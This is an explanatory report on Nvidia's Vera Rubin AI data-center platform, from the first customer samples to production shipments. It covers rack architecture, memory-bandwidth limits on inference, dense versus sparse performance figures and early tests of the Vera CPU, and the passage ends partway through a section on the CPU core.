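# Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform, from the first customer samples to volume shipments

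## What Nvidia announced in February 2026 and what a sample is

Vera Rubin is a computing platform for AI data centers from Nvidia, the largest designer of processors for AI. It combines two main processors, the Rubin GPU and the Vera CPU, with the networking chips that join them. Nvidia sells it mainly as a complete cabinet, the NVL72 rack, with 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. On 25 February 2026 the company told investors that it had sent customers the first samples, which are early units for testing. It said production shipments, of finished units for paid work, would begin in the second half of the year. Production racks were reaching customers by the autumn.

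Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, had announced Rubin as the successor to the Blackwell platform at the Computex trade fair in Taipei in 2024, and had given more detail at GTC, Nvidia's conference, in March 2025. Nvidia launched the platform, with six new chips, at the CES electronics show in Las Vegas on 5 January 2026 (NVIDIA, 2026).

Nvidia announced the samples in one sentence of its *Q4 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), a quarterly conference with stock analysts. Colette Kress, the chief financial officer, said "We shipped our first Vera Rubin samples to customers earlier this week" and added that Nvidia remained "on track to commence production shipments in the second half of the year". The call took place on Wednesday 25 February, so the samples most likely left on Monday the 23rd or Tuesday the 24th. Reports that give the 25th as the shipping date have confused it with the date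 of the call.

Kress said the samples had already shipped, and a listed company that invents a shipment risks a fraud claim from its shareholders. Her statement about production shipments was a forecast. US securities law largely shields forecasts that come with a warning, and Nvidia gave the usual one at the start of the call. The forecast was also loose, since Kress named no quantity and a single production rack shipped on 31 December would have satisfied its wording. Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at Bernstein Research, asked whether Rubin would speed up growth as Blackwell had. Kress replied that it was "too early yet to determine how much", and that it was still unclear how soon Nvidia would be in the market and how soon customers could set up the machines in their data centers.

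Kress also did not say how many samples Nvidia had shipped, who received them, or what form they took. Windows Report's *NVIDIA Ships First Vera Rubin VR200 AI Rack Samples to Customers* describes them as racks, but Kress's words could equally refer to racks, single trays or loose chips.

On the same day, NVIDIA (2026) reported revenue of $68.1 billion for the quarter that ended on 25 January, including $62.3 billion from data centers. That revenue came from older products, mainly Blackwell. Samples add almost nothing to these totals, so revenue is useful evidence about Vera Rubin only once production shipments start.

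### Chips, tokens and racks

A CPU, or central processing unit, is the general-purpose processor in every computer. It has a modest number of powerful cores (the Vera CPU has 88), and each can run a different program full of branches and decisions. A GPU, or graphics processing unit, has thousands of much simpler arithmetic units that do the same operation on many numbers at once. Engineers developed it to draw images, but it also turned out to suit neural networks, which mostly multiply large tables of numbers. In an AI server, the GPUs do this arithmetic, while the CPUs run the operating system, prepare data and hand out the work.

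A language model reads and writes text in tokens, pieces about as long as a short word. To write a token, the GPU has to read the model's weights, the numbers that the model learned in training, out of memory. Memory bandwidth is the number of bytes that a processor can read or write each second, and it puts a ceiling on the speed of a reply that the model writes one token at a time:

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

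If a processor must read 200 gigabytes of weights for each token and can read 2,000 gigabytes a second, it can generate a reply at no more than ten tokens a second, however fast it does the arithmetic. Doubling the bandwidth would raise that limit to twenty. Operators increase total output by serving many users with each pass through the weights, but this doesn't raise the limit for each reply.

AI companies buy whole racks mainly because the largest models do not fit into the memory of one GPU. If an operator spreads a model over many GPUs, each reads only its own share of the weights, and because they read at the same time, their bandwidths add up. The GPUs then have to exchange intermediate results for every token, and a slow link between them would cancel the gain. Nvidia therefore connects the GPUs in a rack with a fast link called NVLink. In NVIDIA's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2025),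 held in August 2025, Huang said that each server box used to be a computer, but since the move from eight GPUs on NVLink to 72, "each rack is a computer". He also said that NVLink "basically amplifies the memory bandwidth". Customers have adopted these racks. On NVIDIA's February call, Kress said that Grace Blackwell systems, the predecessors of the Vera Rubin racks, made up roughly two-thirds of data-center revenue.

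Electricity is another reason, because a data center has a fixed supply, perhaps 100 megawatts or a gigawatt. If its owner sells tokens, output per watt determines how much they can earn. Huang exaggerated when he told the analysts in February that performance per watt was "literally everything", a claim that suits a company selling new hardware. Kress said on the same call that cloud companies had sold out much of their capacity on Nvidia's six-year-old Ampere chips, so buyers short of computing power evidently accept less efficient chips too.

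The product is a rack, and a working Rubin GPU is only part of it. The GPUs also have to run together for months at a time with their CPUs, switches, power supply and cooling, so readers may learn little about the racks from news about the chips.

### From a finished design to paid work

A new machine goes through eight stages: finished design, first silicon, samples, qualification, production start, production shipment, installation and paid work. The stages overlap in practice, and companies use these terms loosely.

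A chip design counts as finished at tape-out, when engineers send the final layout to the factory. Vera Rubin had reached this stage by August 2025. On NVIDIA's call that month, Kress said the platform's chips were "in fab", meaning in the chip factory. Wccftech's *NVIDIA Confirms Rubin Chips Already in Fab* quotes Huang as saying that all six had "ticked up" (probably a mishearing of "taped out") at TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer. At tape-out, the designers think the chip is complete but don't yet know whether it works, because no simulation covers every condition. An error found later can cause months of delay while the factory makes a corrected version.

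First silicon is the first batch of chips to come back from the factory. Engineers then power the chips up and check their functions one by one, which is called bring-up. On 19 November 2025, in NVIDIA's *Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), Kress reported that the silicon had arrived and that Nvidia's teams were doing the bring-up "beautifully". The chips presumably worked at least in part. Kress gave no figures for clock speed, power draw or yield (the share of chips on a wafer that work), so outsiders could not tell how far the chips were from a product.

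The samples followed three months later. When a company gives samples to outsiders, it has units that run well enough for others to test and find faults in. That is real progress from a bring-up in its own laboratories. But engineers can pick samples by hand from a batch with many failures, assemble them differently from the final product, or run them below full speed, so a delivery of samples is weak evidence that factories can make thousands of identical units.

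During qualification, recipients test the hardware against their own requirements. They check whether it stays within its heat and power limits, whether their software gives correct results on it, and whether parts fail under sustained load. Nvidia tests the parts it buys, such as memory, the same way. A pass means one buyer found one version of a part good enough for volume use. It does not show whether the supplier can deliver that volume. Companies have little reason to publish the results, so outsiders seldom hear of them.

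The start of production is the step most easily misread, because it does not mean that production units have shipped. On 16 March 2026, three weeks after the first samples, NVIDIA (2026) announced that seven chips were "in full production". On 31 May, NVIDIA (2026) announced that the platform was "ramping into full production", with Taiwan's server makers building systems. The two statements are compatible because the first concerns chips and the second concerns complete systems.

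Customers can hardly have finished testing a new platform within three weeks, so Nvidia must have begun making the chips before it had their results. It has little choice, because lead times are long. On Nvidia's August call, C.J. Muse, an analyst at Cantor Fitzgerald, put the time from a wafer entering the factory to a finished rack at 12 months. If that held for Rubin, racks for the second half of 2026 needed wafers that entered the factory in the second half of 2025, before any customer had a sample. Muse's figure is an estimate, and Nvidia may have rushed the first racks, but even with a lead time of six months, racks for July 2026 needed wafers in January. This schedule is risky because if a customer's tests turn up a fault in March, Nvidia has to rework or scrap whatever is already in production.

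Kress promised production shipments for the second half of 2026. These are the first step that brings Nvidia sales on any scale, so outsiders can check them against reported revenue. They show that the whole supply chain, including rack assembly, can produce a machine fit for sale, but not how fast it can do so. The ramp, or the rise from the first units to full volume, can take several quarters. As an indication of full volume, Kress put the output of Blackwell racks at about 1,000 a week in August 2025. On Nvidia's November call, Kress said she expected a fast ramp for Rubin because it remained compatible with Grace Blackwell and because suppliers and cloud partners had "mastered" building and installing such racks. This argument is good for frames, factories and floor space, but weaker for the chips and memory, which are new.

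The buyer then installs the rack by connecting it to power, liquid cooling and the network, and starts it. Nvidia has since said that its partners CoreWeave, Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure, Oracle Cloud Infrastructure and Nebius, which all rent out computing power, have racks running. A running rack proves that the hardware works outside Nvidia's premises, but it may still be running only tests, and a company needs only one running rack to be listed.

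Paid work begins when the rack trains a model or serves users for money. The best evidence comes from the buyer's side, such as a cloud service that customers can rent or a customer's report of having used it. How many racks are in use and how well they perform are separate questions.

### Who receives samples

Nvidia did not name the recipients in February. Its results release lists Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure and Oracle among the first companies due to offer Vera Rubin, which makes them likely candidates. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia delivers first Vera Rubin AI GPU samples to customers* reports that some partners get complete NVL72 racks, and that chips also go to companies that build AI servers, such as Foxconn, Quanta, Supermicro and Wistron.

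Customers get different parts because they have different things to prepare. A cloud company needs a rack to check whether it suits the power and cooling in its buildings and whether the company's own management software can spot a failing component. A server maker has to set up assembly lines and test stations, and can start with chips, boards or single trays. A software team adapting programs to the new processor can do much of its work with one GPU, which is enough to reveal arithmetic mistakes, but finding mistakes in how 72 GPUs exchange data requires running all 72.

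Tom's Hardware also reports a market rumor that Nvidia meant to supply finished compute trays, the removable units that hold the GPUs, the CPUs and their cooling, which would leave server makers very little to design. Williams repeats a similar story as "industry chatter" in *Nvidia Vera Rubin GPU samples ship to customers ahead of 2026 ramp*. If the rumor was right, a server maker's sample tray was probably close to the final product, and its engineers mainly had to test the rack around it. The arrangement would save each maker months of board design, but a fault in Nvidia's tray would affect all of them at once.

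### Whether sampling means that the specifications are final

Tom's Hardware also concluded from the samples that Nvidia had "almost certainly" frozen the performance and power specifications by then. Williams is more cautious, writing that such a milestone "typically signals" a freeze. The inference is reasonable, because a cloud company cannot plan the cooling for a rack whose power draw may still rise, and its test results are much less useful if the product changes afterwards.

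A company can still adjust a product after shipping samples. Firmware, the built-in software that controls a chip, sets clock speeds and power limits, so Nvidia can change both without changing the silicon. Memory speed depends on what the memory makers can deliver in volume, which they may not know when the first samples ship. A strong rival product also gives Nvidia a reason to raise the platform's specifications late.

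The inference would be false if Nvidia decided, after shipping the samples, to raise or lower the peak speed, memory capacity, memory bandwidth or power limit of the Rubin GPU or the NVL72 rack. Faster results from better software would not make it false, because the hardware stays the same. Neither would a separate product such as Rubin Ultra, the improved version Nvidia plans for 2027.

Nvidia revised Rubin's figures between announcement and shipment, but it is hard to establish when it made each revision. Outsiders see only the date on which Nvidia publishes a figure, and a number first published in March may reflect a decision made in January. The samples alone make it probable, but not almost certain, that Nvidia had settled the figures by the time it sent the samples out. The evidence is stronger for the power limit, which customers have to build around, than for speed, since a late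 increase in speed would inconvenience nobody.

### Nvidia's fiscal calendar

Much of the later evidence on shipments comes from Nvidia's quarterly results, which do not follow calendar quarters. Nvidia's fiscal year ends on the last Sunday of January and is named for the year in which it ends. Fiscal 2026 ended on 25 January 2026, so the February 2026 earnings call is labelled "Q4 2026" and the August 2025 call "Q2 2026". Fiscal and calendar years are often confused. Windows Report, for instance, gives Nvidia's fiscal 2026 revenue of $215.9 billion as its revenue for 2025. The error matters little for a full year, because fiscal 2026 covers nearly the same months as calendar 2025, but a reader who mistakes a fiscal quarter for a calendar quarter can misdate a shipment by most of a year.

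Kress was referring to the calendar year when she said "the second half of the year". On NVIDIA's November 2025 call, she had said the ramp would start in the "second half of 2026". That phrase makes sense only for calendar 2026, because the second half of fiscal 2026 was already under way and the chips had only just come back from the factory. The promised window therefore ran from 1 July to 31 December 2026, which overlaps three fiscal quarters.

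| Quarter of fiscal 2027 | Dates | Part of the promised window |
|---|---|---|
| First | 26 January to 26 April 2026 | None |
| Second | 27 April to 26 July 2026 | 1 to 26 July |
| Third | 27 July to 25 October 2026 | The whole quarter |
| Fourth | 26 October 2026 to 31 January 2027 | 26 October to 31 December |

Nvidia reports about a month after a quarter ends, and it scheduled its third-quarter results for 17 November 2026. It won't report revenue from racks shipped in November and December until early 2027, when it will combine that revenue with January's. That fourth quarter has 14 weeks instead of 13, which will make its total look somewhat better than those of the other quarters.

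## How a Vera Rubin rack is built and how it produces an answer

### The Rubin GPU

A Rubin GPU is a package containing two large compute dies, which do the arithmetic, and eight stacks of HBM4 memory beside them. TSMC makes the processor on its 3-nanometer process, according to Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD*. The processor has 336 billion transistors, compared with 208 billion in Blackwell, according to Aubrey's *Inside the NVIDIA Rubin Platform*, Nvidia's technical description from January 2026.

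The dies contain 224 streaming multiprocessors, blocks that each have their own scheduler, a small fast memory and arithmetic units. A program divides its work into many pieces, and the GPU assigns them to whichever blocks are free. Each block also has four tensor cores, 896 in all. Nvidia's headline speeds are for these cores, which multiply two small tables of numbers in one operation, while an ordinary arithmetic unit multiplies a single pair of numbers.

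Faster tensor cores help only if the rest of the chip keeps up. Language models use a step called attention, which weighs every earlier token by its relevance to the current one. This step needs many exponentials, which units separate from the tensor cores compute. According to Aubrey, each Blackwell block computes 16 exponentials per clock cycle, and each Rubin block computes 32 or 64, depending on the precision.

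High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of stacked memory dies joined to the processor by a very wide set of short wires. In HBM4, this connection is twice as wide as in Blackwell's HBM3e. Each stack holds 36 GB, for a total of 288 GB per GPU. In January Nvidia promised that the GPU would read 22 terabytes a second, but its current figure is 19.2. At that rate, reading the whole memory once takes 15 milliseconds.

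### From the board to the rack

Two Rubin GPUs and one Vera CPU share a board, which Nvidia calls a superchip. The CPU has up to 1.5 terabytes of its own memory, of the low-power type found in laptops. A link called NVLink-C2C carries 1.8 terabytes a second between the CPU and GPUs and lets either side access the other's memory without software copying the data first. The CPU's memory delivers at most 1.2 terabytes a second, a sixteenth of what one GPU gets from its HBM4, so it suits data that the GPUs need only occasionally.

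Each compute tray holds two superchips and the network chips. Eighteen compute trays and nine switch trays make up an NVL72 rack.

| Unit | Rubin GPUs | Vera CPUs | HBM4 | Other chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superchip | 2 | 1 | 576 GB | None |
| Compute tray | 4 | 2 | 1,152 GB | 8 ConnectX-9, 1 BlueField-4 |
| NVL72 rack | 72 | 36 | 20.7 TB | 144 ConnectX-9, 18 BlueField-4, 36 NVLink 6 switches |

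Workers had to connect many cables and hoses by hand in Blackwell trays. In the new tray, the parts plug into a circuit board across the middle. NVIDIA says in its March post on the Vera Rubin POD (a group of 40 racks) that this cuts tray assembly time from nearly two hours to five minutes. If so, it removes one obstacle to increasing production quickly, though the five minutes don't include testing the tray or making its chips.

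On its product page, Nvidia counts 1,296 chips in a rack, which matches the sum of the parts. The 72 GPU packages each have 12 pieces of silicon: two compute dies, eight memory stacks and two more, presumably for input and output. The 36 CPUs have six each, bringing the total to 1,080. The other 216 are in the 36 switch chips, 144 ConnectX-9 chips and 18 two-die BlueField-4 packages. The 576 memory stacks come from outside suppliers, so a shortage of one part can delay racks even when Nvidia has every other chip in stock.

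The switch trays turn 72 GPUs into one computer. Each tray has four NVLink 6 switch chips, and any GPU can reach any other through just one of them. Each GPU now gets 3 terabytes a second of NVLink bandwidth, down from the 3.6 Nvidia first announced. That figure counts both directions, so a GPU can send 1.5 terabytes a second while receiving as much. When many GPUs each hold part of a sum, the switch can also add the parts and send back the total, which Aubrey says removes up to half of the traffic for these sums.

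About 5,000 copper cables, totaling more than two miles, connect the trays at the back of the rack. In a press session transcribed in Tom's Hardware's *GTC 2026* (2026), Ian Buck, Nvidia's vice president for data-center computing, said that copper is fast and cheap over short distances and needs no lasers or signal boosters, which draw a lot of power. But copper works only if the GPUs sit very close together, which Buck said was one of the reasons Nvidia switched to liquid cooling.

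An operator can replace a switch tray while the rack keeps working, because the remaining switches carry the traffic. Repairing a compute tray takes it and its four GPUs offline.

### The chips that connect racks

Training a large model takes thousands of GPUs, far more than one rack holds. Each GPU exchanges data with GPUs in other racks through two ConnectX-9 network chips, which together carry 1.6 terabits (0.2 terabytes) a second in each direction. NVLink is seven and a half times as fast, so software keeps the heaviest exchanges inside a rack when it can.

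ConnectX-9 also spaces out the packets it sends so that queues do not build up in the switches. Queues are a risk because, in AI work, thousands of GPUs tend to finish a calculation at the same moment and all transmit at once.

Spectrum-6 is the Ethernet switch chip at the other end of those cables. It sits in separate networking racks and handles 102.4 terabits a second through 512 ports. That is enough for 64 GPUs at full speed, fewer than one NVL72 rack contains, so large installations need many switches in layers. To address this, Nvidia splits each GPU's connection into parallel networks, called planes. Nvidia said in August 2026 that two layers of switches could then join 512,000 GPUs, and that a system with eight planes keeps about 90 percent of its bandwidth if one plane fails. Customers can choose Nvidia's InfiniBand switches instead.

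BlueField-4 combines a processor with a ConnectX-9 and handles storage access, encryption and the separation of one customer's work from another's. In ordinary servers these jobs run on the main CPU, where they compete with the customer's own programs. A cloud company also gains some security, because it can rent out a whole tray and still control the network from a chip that the customer's software cannot reach. Nvidia's accounts differ on which processor BlueField-4 contains. Aubrey describes a 64-core Grace, the older CPU, while the March post describes a Vera in the BlueField-4 for storage racks.

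These, together with the CPU, the GPU and the NVLink switch, are the six chips Nvidia launched in January. Nvidia added a seventh, a processor called the Groq 3 LPU, on 16 March. The LPU and Spectrum-6 are each housed in a separate rack, so an NVL72 rack contains only five of the seven chips.

### One request, from prompt to reply

Suppose someone sends 32,000 tokens of documents to Kimi K2, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and asks a question about them. The request reaches the rack over the data center's network. A CPU turns the text into tokens and assigns the request to a group of GPUs.

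The GPUs first read the whole prompt, a phase called prefill. Since all the prompt's tokens are already known, the GPUs can process them in parallel. They store intermediate results for each token in the KV cache (for "keys" and "values"), so they don't have to process the prompt again for every word of the answer. Prefill ends with the first token of the reply, so it determines how long the user waits for the reply to start.

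The GPUs then generate the remaining tokens, a stage called decode. Each token depends on the one before, so the GPUs must run through every layer of the model once per token. Kimi K2 is a mixture-of-experts model, meaning most of its layers contain many separate blocks of weights, called experts, and each token uses only a few of them. In such a layer, the GPUs first compute attention, which requires reading the KV cache. A small network then selects eight of the layer's 384 experts. These may be on different GPUs, so NVLink carries the token's data to them and the results back. After the last layer, the GPUs choose a token and start again.

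If the model's output includes a database query or code to run, a CPU runs it, and the result goes through prefill as new input. An agent that makes many such calls can leave expensive GPUs idle while a slow CPU finishes, which is Nvidia's main argument for designing its own CPU.

The ceiling that memory bandwidth puts on a reply's speed is one half of a simple rule, which tells what limits each phase. A processor has to carry out the operations in a step as well as move the bytes. It can do both at once, so whichever takes longer sets the minimum:

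time for a step ≥ the larger of (operations ÷ peak speed) and (bytes moved ÷ memory bandwidth)

*Should You Split Decode?* (Hadidi, 2026) lists the published sizes of Kimi K2, which has 1.04 trillion weights and uses 32 billion of them for each token. In the 8-bit format FP8 each weight takes one byte, so the model fills 1,040 GB. Three Rubin GPUs hold 864 GB and four hold 1,152 GB, so the smallest part of the rack that can run the model is one compute tray, which has four GPUs. Together they have a peak of 70 petaflops in FP8 (a petaflop is a million billion operations a second) and read 76.8 terabytes a second.

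For prefill, each token needs about 64 billion operations, a multiplication and an addition for each weight it uses. The 32,000 tokens together need about two million billion operations, which take the tray at least 29 milliseconds. That many tokens will use practically every expert, so the tray has to read all 1,040 GB, but only once, which takes 14 milliseconds. Arithmetic therefore limits the speed of prefill. This estimate leaves out the operations for attention, which would make the arithmetic take even longer.

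The arithmetic takes only about twice as long as reading the weights, and that ratio depends on the length of the prompt. Below roughly 15,000 tokens, reading the weights would take longer, so memory bandwidth limits a short question processed alone. The usual claim that arithmetic limits prefill holds for long prompts, or for servers that combine many short ones.

During decode, one token again needs 64 billion operations, which take less than a microsecond. But the tray must read 32 GB of weights to do them. It must also read the KV cache, which at 35 kilobytes per token comes to 1.1 GB for this prompt. Reading these 33 GB takes 0.43 milliseconds, more than 400 times as long as the arithmetic on the weights. That limits the reply to about 2,300 tokens a second. Real replies are far slower, because the GPUs must also exchange data in every layer and the eight chosen experts are seldom spread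 evenly across the four GPUs.

No operator would reserve a tray for one user. If 64 people with prompts of this length share it, their tokens will together use about three-quarters of the experts, assuming the experts are chosen at random. The tray then reads about 840 GB per step, which takes 11 milliseconds, so each user gets at most about 90 tokens a second.

The same calculation shows how much time NVLink can save. Eighteen separate trays could serve 1,152 users in this way, each with its own copy of the model. If the rack works as one computer, it needs only one copy, and all 72 GPUs share the reading. A step for 1,152 users then moves about 2,330 GB at 1,382 terabytes a second, which takes 1.7 milliseconds, less than a sixth of the time the separate trays need. Traffic between the GPUs will reduce this saving, as will the weights that must be copied to every GPU.

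| Step with Kimi K2 in FP8 | Hardware | Arithmetic on weights | Memory reads | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefill of 32,000 tokens | One tray | 29 ms | 14 ms | Arithmetic |
| One token for 1 user | One tray | 0.001 ms | 0.43 ms | Memory |
| One token each for 64 users | One tray | 0.06 ms | 11 ms | Memory |
| One token each for 1,152 users | Whole rack | 0.06 ms | 1.7 ms | Memory |

These are lower limits, and for decode they also omit the arithmetic of attention, which grows with the context and brings the two times closer together. Hadidi built a fuller model that includes attention, communication and queues, and used it to simulate 64 deployments of several kinds of chip. Doubling the memory bandwidth shortened the time per token by 39 to 49 percent, out of a possible 50, while doubling the arithmetic speed shortened it by at most 1.8 percent. These results are simulations, not measurements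 on Rubin racks, and Hadidi worked for a competing chip company, d-Matrix, during part of the project. But the results agree with the simple rule, and the gap between the two effects is too wide for modest errors in the model to matter.

Operators often run the two phases on separate GPUs because they strain different parts of the hardware, and on shared GPUs one long prompt can delay the next token for everyone else. The prefill GPUs then have to send the finished KV cache to the decode GPUs. In the example, the cache is 1.1 GB, which takes less than a millisecond to send over NVLink and about six milliseconds between racks. This delay matters little because it occurs only once per request. Nvidia's Dynamo software manages the division of work, which Hadidi calls standard practice in the industry.

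### What the Groq 3 LPX adds, and what became of the Rubin CPX

If memory bandwidth limits decode, faster memory should speed it up. The Groq 3 LPU (language processing unit) is meant to provide that speedup. Nvidia licensed the technology behind it from Groq, a chip start-up, and hired most of Groq's engineers. The LPX rack holds 256 of these chips.

An LPU keeps its data in SRAM, memory built into the processor next to the arithmetic units, rather than in HBM. NVIDIA puts each LPU's memory bandwidth at 150 terabytes a second, nearly eight times that of a Rubin GPU. But SRAM takes up much more silicon per bit than HBM, so an LPU has only 500 megabytes of it, less than a five-hundredth of the GPU's memory. A full LPX rack has 128 gigabytes. Running a very large model with long contexts on LPUs alone would take dozens of racks, which Buck admitted makes no economic sense.

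Nvidia therefore divides the work within each layer. The GPUs compute attention and keep the KV cache, which grows with every user and every token. The LPUs hold the experts' weights, which are needed at every step and never change. According to Tom's Hardware's transcript, the GPUs send intermediate results to the LPUs, which run the experts and return the data to the GPUs for the next layer's attention.

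This means a great deal of traffic. Hadidi counts 116 transfers per token for DeepSeek-V3, because each of the model's 58 expert layers needs one transfer out and one back. At 1,000 tokens a second, the speed Buck named as the goal, each transfer and the calculation that follows it must together take less than nine microseconds. LPUs also follow a timetable that software fixes in advance to the clock cycle, while GPUs do not. According to ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA's Groq 3 LPU Accelerators for Heterogeneous AI Compute* (2026), a report on Nvidia's talk at the Hot Chips conference in August, a separate reprogrammable chip mediates between the two.

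Buck said that two LPX racks and one NVL72 rack could together serve the largest models at this speed. It is hard to see how all the experts would fit in two LPX racks, which hold 256 GB. This generation of LPU has no 4-bit arithmetic, so at one byte per weight Kimi K2 would need about eight LPX racks. Perhaps some of the experts stay on the GPUs, which can also run them. ServeTheHome also describes using the LPX and NVL72 racks for speculative decoding, where they exchange only draft tokens. A small model, which would easily fit in an LPX rack, guesses the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass.

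An NVL72 rack doesn't need an LPX. Buck said that the NVL72 can serve every kind of model and that the LPX adds nothing for most of today's market, such as ordinary chatbots and recommendation systems. The LPX makes individual replies faster but lowers total output per watt, so whether it is profitable depends on how much customers will pay for speed. On 24 August 2026, Nvidia announced that the LPX was in full production and named Nebius as the first cloud company to adopt it. Neither event is evidence about NVL72 shipments.

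Nvidia announced the Rubin CPX in 2025 as a chip for prefill. Because prefill needs arithmetic more than bandwidth, Nvidia gave the chip 128 GB of GDDR7, the cheaper memory used in graphics cards, instead of HBM. According to the reference page *Rubin CPX*, the chip was to have a peak of 30 petaflops and be released at the end of 2026.

Nvidia dropped Rubin CPX in favor of the LPU. "We've pulled CPX," Buck told reporters in March 2026, adding that it was "still a good idea". Nvidia wanted to concentrate on decode, and operators can handle prefill adequately by assigning more ordinary GPUs to it. CRN's *Nvidia Puts Groq LPU, Vera CPU And Bluefield-4 DPU* described the CPX rack as on hold, and Wccftech's *NVIDIA's Rubin CPX Is Off the Roadmap, Replaced by Groq LPUs* reports that the idea may return with Feynman, a later generation, but it will not be available for Vera Rubin systems. Nvidia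 dropped CPX about three weeks after the first Vera Rubin samples went out, so samples of one product in a family are weak evidence that the others will ship.

### NVFP4, and dense and sparse speeds

Nvidia rates the same GPU at a peak of 50 petaflops for inference (running a finished model), 35 for training and 17.5 in FP8. The differences come from the number format and from whether Nvidia counts multiplications the chip skips.

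A format with fewer bits is less precise, but it takes less memory and needs smaller circuits, so a chip can do more operations at once. FP8 has 8 bits and can represent at most 256 values. NVFP4 has 4 bits and can represent only 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4, 6 and their negatives. These values would be far too coarse for a whole model on a single scale, so NVFP4 divides the numbers into blocks of 16 and stores a scale factor with each block. If the scale factor is 0.1, for instance, a weight of 0.32 is divided by 0.1 to give 3.2. The nearest available value is 3, so the chip works with 0.3. A block of larger weights gets a larger scale factor. Each block's factor takes 8 bits, which raises the average to 4.5 bits per number, and one more factor applies to the whole table.

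Only some parts of a model tolerate this rounding. Buck said that Nvidia's engineers mix NVFP4, FP8 and 16-bit arithmetic within one model and test which combinations keep its answers accurate. A real model's speed will therefore fall somewhere between the peak speeds for the different formats.

NVFP4 helps decode mainly by reducing the amount of data to be read. The 32 billion weights that Kimi K2 uses for each token shrink from 32 GB to 18 GB. Reading less data, rather than faster arithmetic, cuts the minimum time per token for a single user on one tray from 0.43 to 0.25 milliseconds.

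A dense figure counts only the operations the chip carries out. A sparse figure assumes that some values are zero and also counts the multiplications the chip can skip because they add nothing to the result. NVIDIA's footnotes label the 50 petaflops figure as sparse and the 35 and 17.5 petaflops figures as dense. The terms "inference" and "training" obscure this difference because they suggest two kinds of work, though the tensor cores are the same.

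Blackwell's sparse mode requires two of every four neighboring weights to be zero. Developers have to prune a model to achieve this and usually train it further to recover lost accuracy, and few do. Rubin uses a different method. Aubrey attributes the 50 petaflops to "adaptive compression" in the hardware, which is supposed to preserve accuracy, but does not say how many zeros a model must contain or how much a typical one gains. Ordinary models may get some of the extra 43 percent over the dense speed, but a buyer cannot count on it without a test.

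The choice matters most in comparisons with Blackwell. Aubrey's claim that Rubin has up to five times Blackwell's inference speed compares Rubin's 50 petaflops per GPU with Blackwell's dense figure of 10. Nvidia's specifications for the GB200, the first Blackwell rack, also list a sparse figure of 20 petaflops per GPU, which reduces the advantage to two and a half times.

| Per GPU | Blackwell (GB200) | Rubin | Ratio |
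|---|---|---|---|
| NVFP4, sparse | 20 petaflops | 50 petaflops | 2.5 |
| NVFP4, dense | 10 petaflops | 35 petaflops | 3.5 |
| FP8, dense | 5 petaflops | 17.5 petaflops | 3.5 |
| Memory bandwidth | 8 TB/s | 19.2 TB/s | 2.4 |

A buyer should compare dense figures with dense figures, in the format their own models will use. For training and long prompts, Rubin's peak is 35 petaflops against Blackwell's 10 in NVFP4, and 17.5 against 5 in FP8, so its peak is 3.5 times as fast in either format. Compared with Blackwell Ultra, the improved version that Nvidia has shipped since 2025, Rubin is 2.3 times as fast in NVFP4 (35 against 15). Bandwidth limits decode, so the last line of the table is a better guide to decode speed.

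The 3,600 petaflops that Nvidia gives for an NVL72 rack is 72 times the sparse figure of 50 petaflops per GPU. At the dense figure of 35, the rack reaches 2,520. Nvidia's "60 exaflops" (60,000 petaflops) for the 40 racks of a Vera Rubin POD must also be mostly sparse, since the POD's 1,152 GPUs reach 57,600 petaflops at the sparse rate and only 40,320 at the dense rate.

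## What tests of an early Vera CPU found

Buyers seldom publish what they learn from samples, but several outsiders have published tests of early Vera CPUs. The most thorough came from the University of Bristol in November 2026. In *NVIDIA Vera* (2026), Moore, Green and McIntosh-Smith compared an engineering sample of Vera with Grace, the CPU in Nvidia's Blackwell racks, and with one server chip each from AMD and Intel. They started with small programs that each measure a single property, such as memory speed, and ended with six applications that British scientists use often. They used the same compiler for all four chips.

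| Chip | Cores | Where it ran | Measured memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Vera | 88 | Engineering sample | 1,088 GB/s |
| Nvidia Grace | 72 | Isambard 3, a supercomputer in Bristol | 449 GB/s |
| AMD EPYC 9R45 (Turin) | 96 | Amazon's cloud | 332 GB/s |
| Intel Xeon 6975P-C (Granite Rapids) | 96 | Amazon's cloud | 553 GB/s |

### Why agents need fast CPUs

An agent is a language model that uses tools to work on a task. It often has to wait while a CPU runs its code in a sandbox, an isolated environment where mistakes do no harm elsewhere. Each step in the code usually needs the result of the one before, so the speed of a single core matters.

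Suppose an agent needs 50 rounds to finish a task, and each round takes four seconds on the GPUs and two on the CPU. The task takes 300 seconds. A CPU with cores twice as fast would shorten it to 250, and no CPU could get it below 200. Extra cores would let the operator run more agents at once but would not speed up this one if its code runs on a single core. The GPUs can serve other users during the two seconds, but the waiting agent's KV cache still takes up memory.

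Reinforcement learning needs fast CPUs for a similar reason. In this kind of training, a model attempts many tasks and learns from the scores, and scoring an attempt often requires running code. If the next training step needs the whole batch, it has to wait for the slowest attempt. Nvidia's white paper, reprinted by GamesBeat as *Nvidia Vera CPU Architecture*, reports a 1.8-fold advantage for Vera in this work. Cozma and Lam (2026), in *NVIDIA's Vera Whitepaper Has a Thread Loose*, object that the only support for this number is an unlabeled pictogram.

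Nvidia says it designed Vera for agents. Jake Roach, who tested the chip for Tom's Hardware in *Benchmarking Nvidia's Vera CPU for the data center*, thinks it's a stretch to say that anyone designed a CPU for a shift in demand that began six months earlier. The dates support him, since Nvidia published compiler support for the new core in March 2025 (Larabel, 2026, *NVIDIA Vera CPU Benchmarks*) and must have settled much of the design by then. *Nvidia Vera's High-Bandwidth Architecture Targets the Agentic-AI Era* (xpu.pub, 2026) more plausibly attributes the chip's high bandwidth to its main job of moving data to and from GPUs. Agents can also benefit from this design.

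### The Olympus core

A core runs through a few billion clock cycles a second. In each cycle it fetches instructions, decodes them (works out what operation each one stands for) and passes them to the units that carry them out. Olympus can decode ten instructions per cycle. Moore and colleagues give a sustained rate of six operations per cycle for Grace's core and a recent Intel core, and eight for AMD's. These numbers are only roughly comparable, because each design breaks instructions into operations differently.

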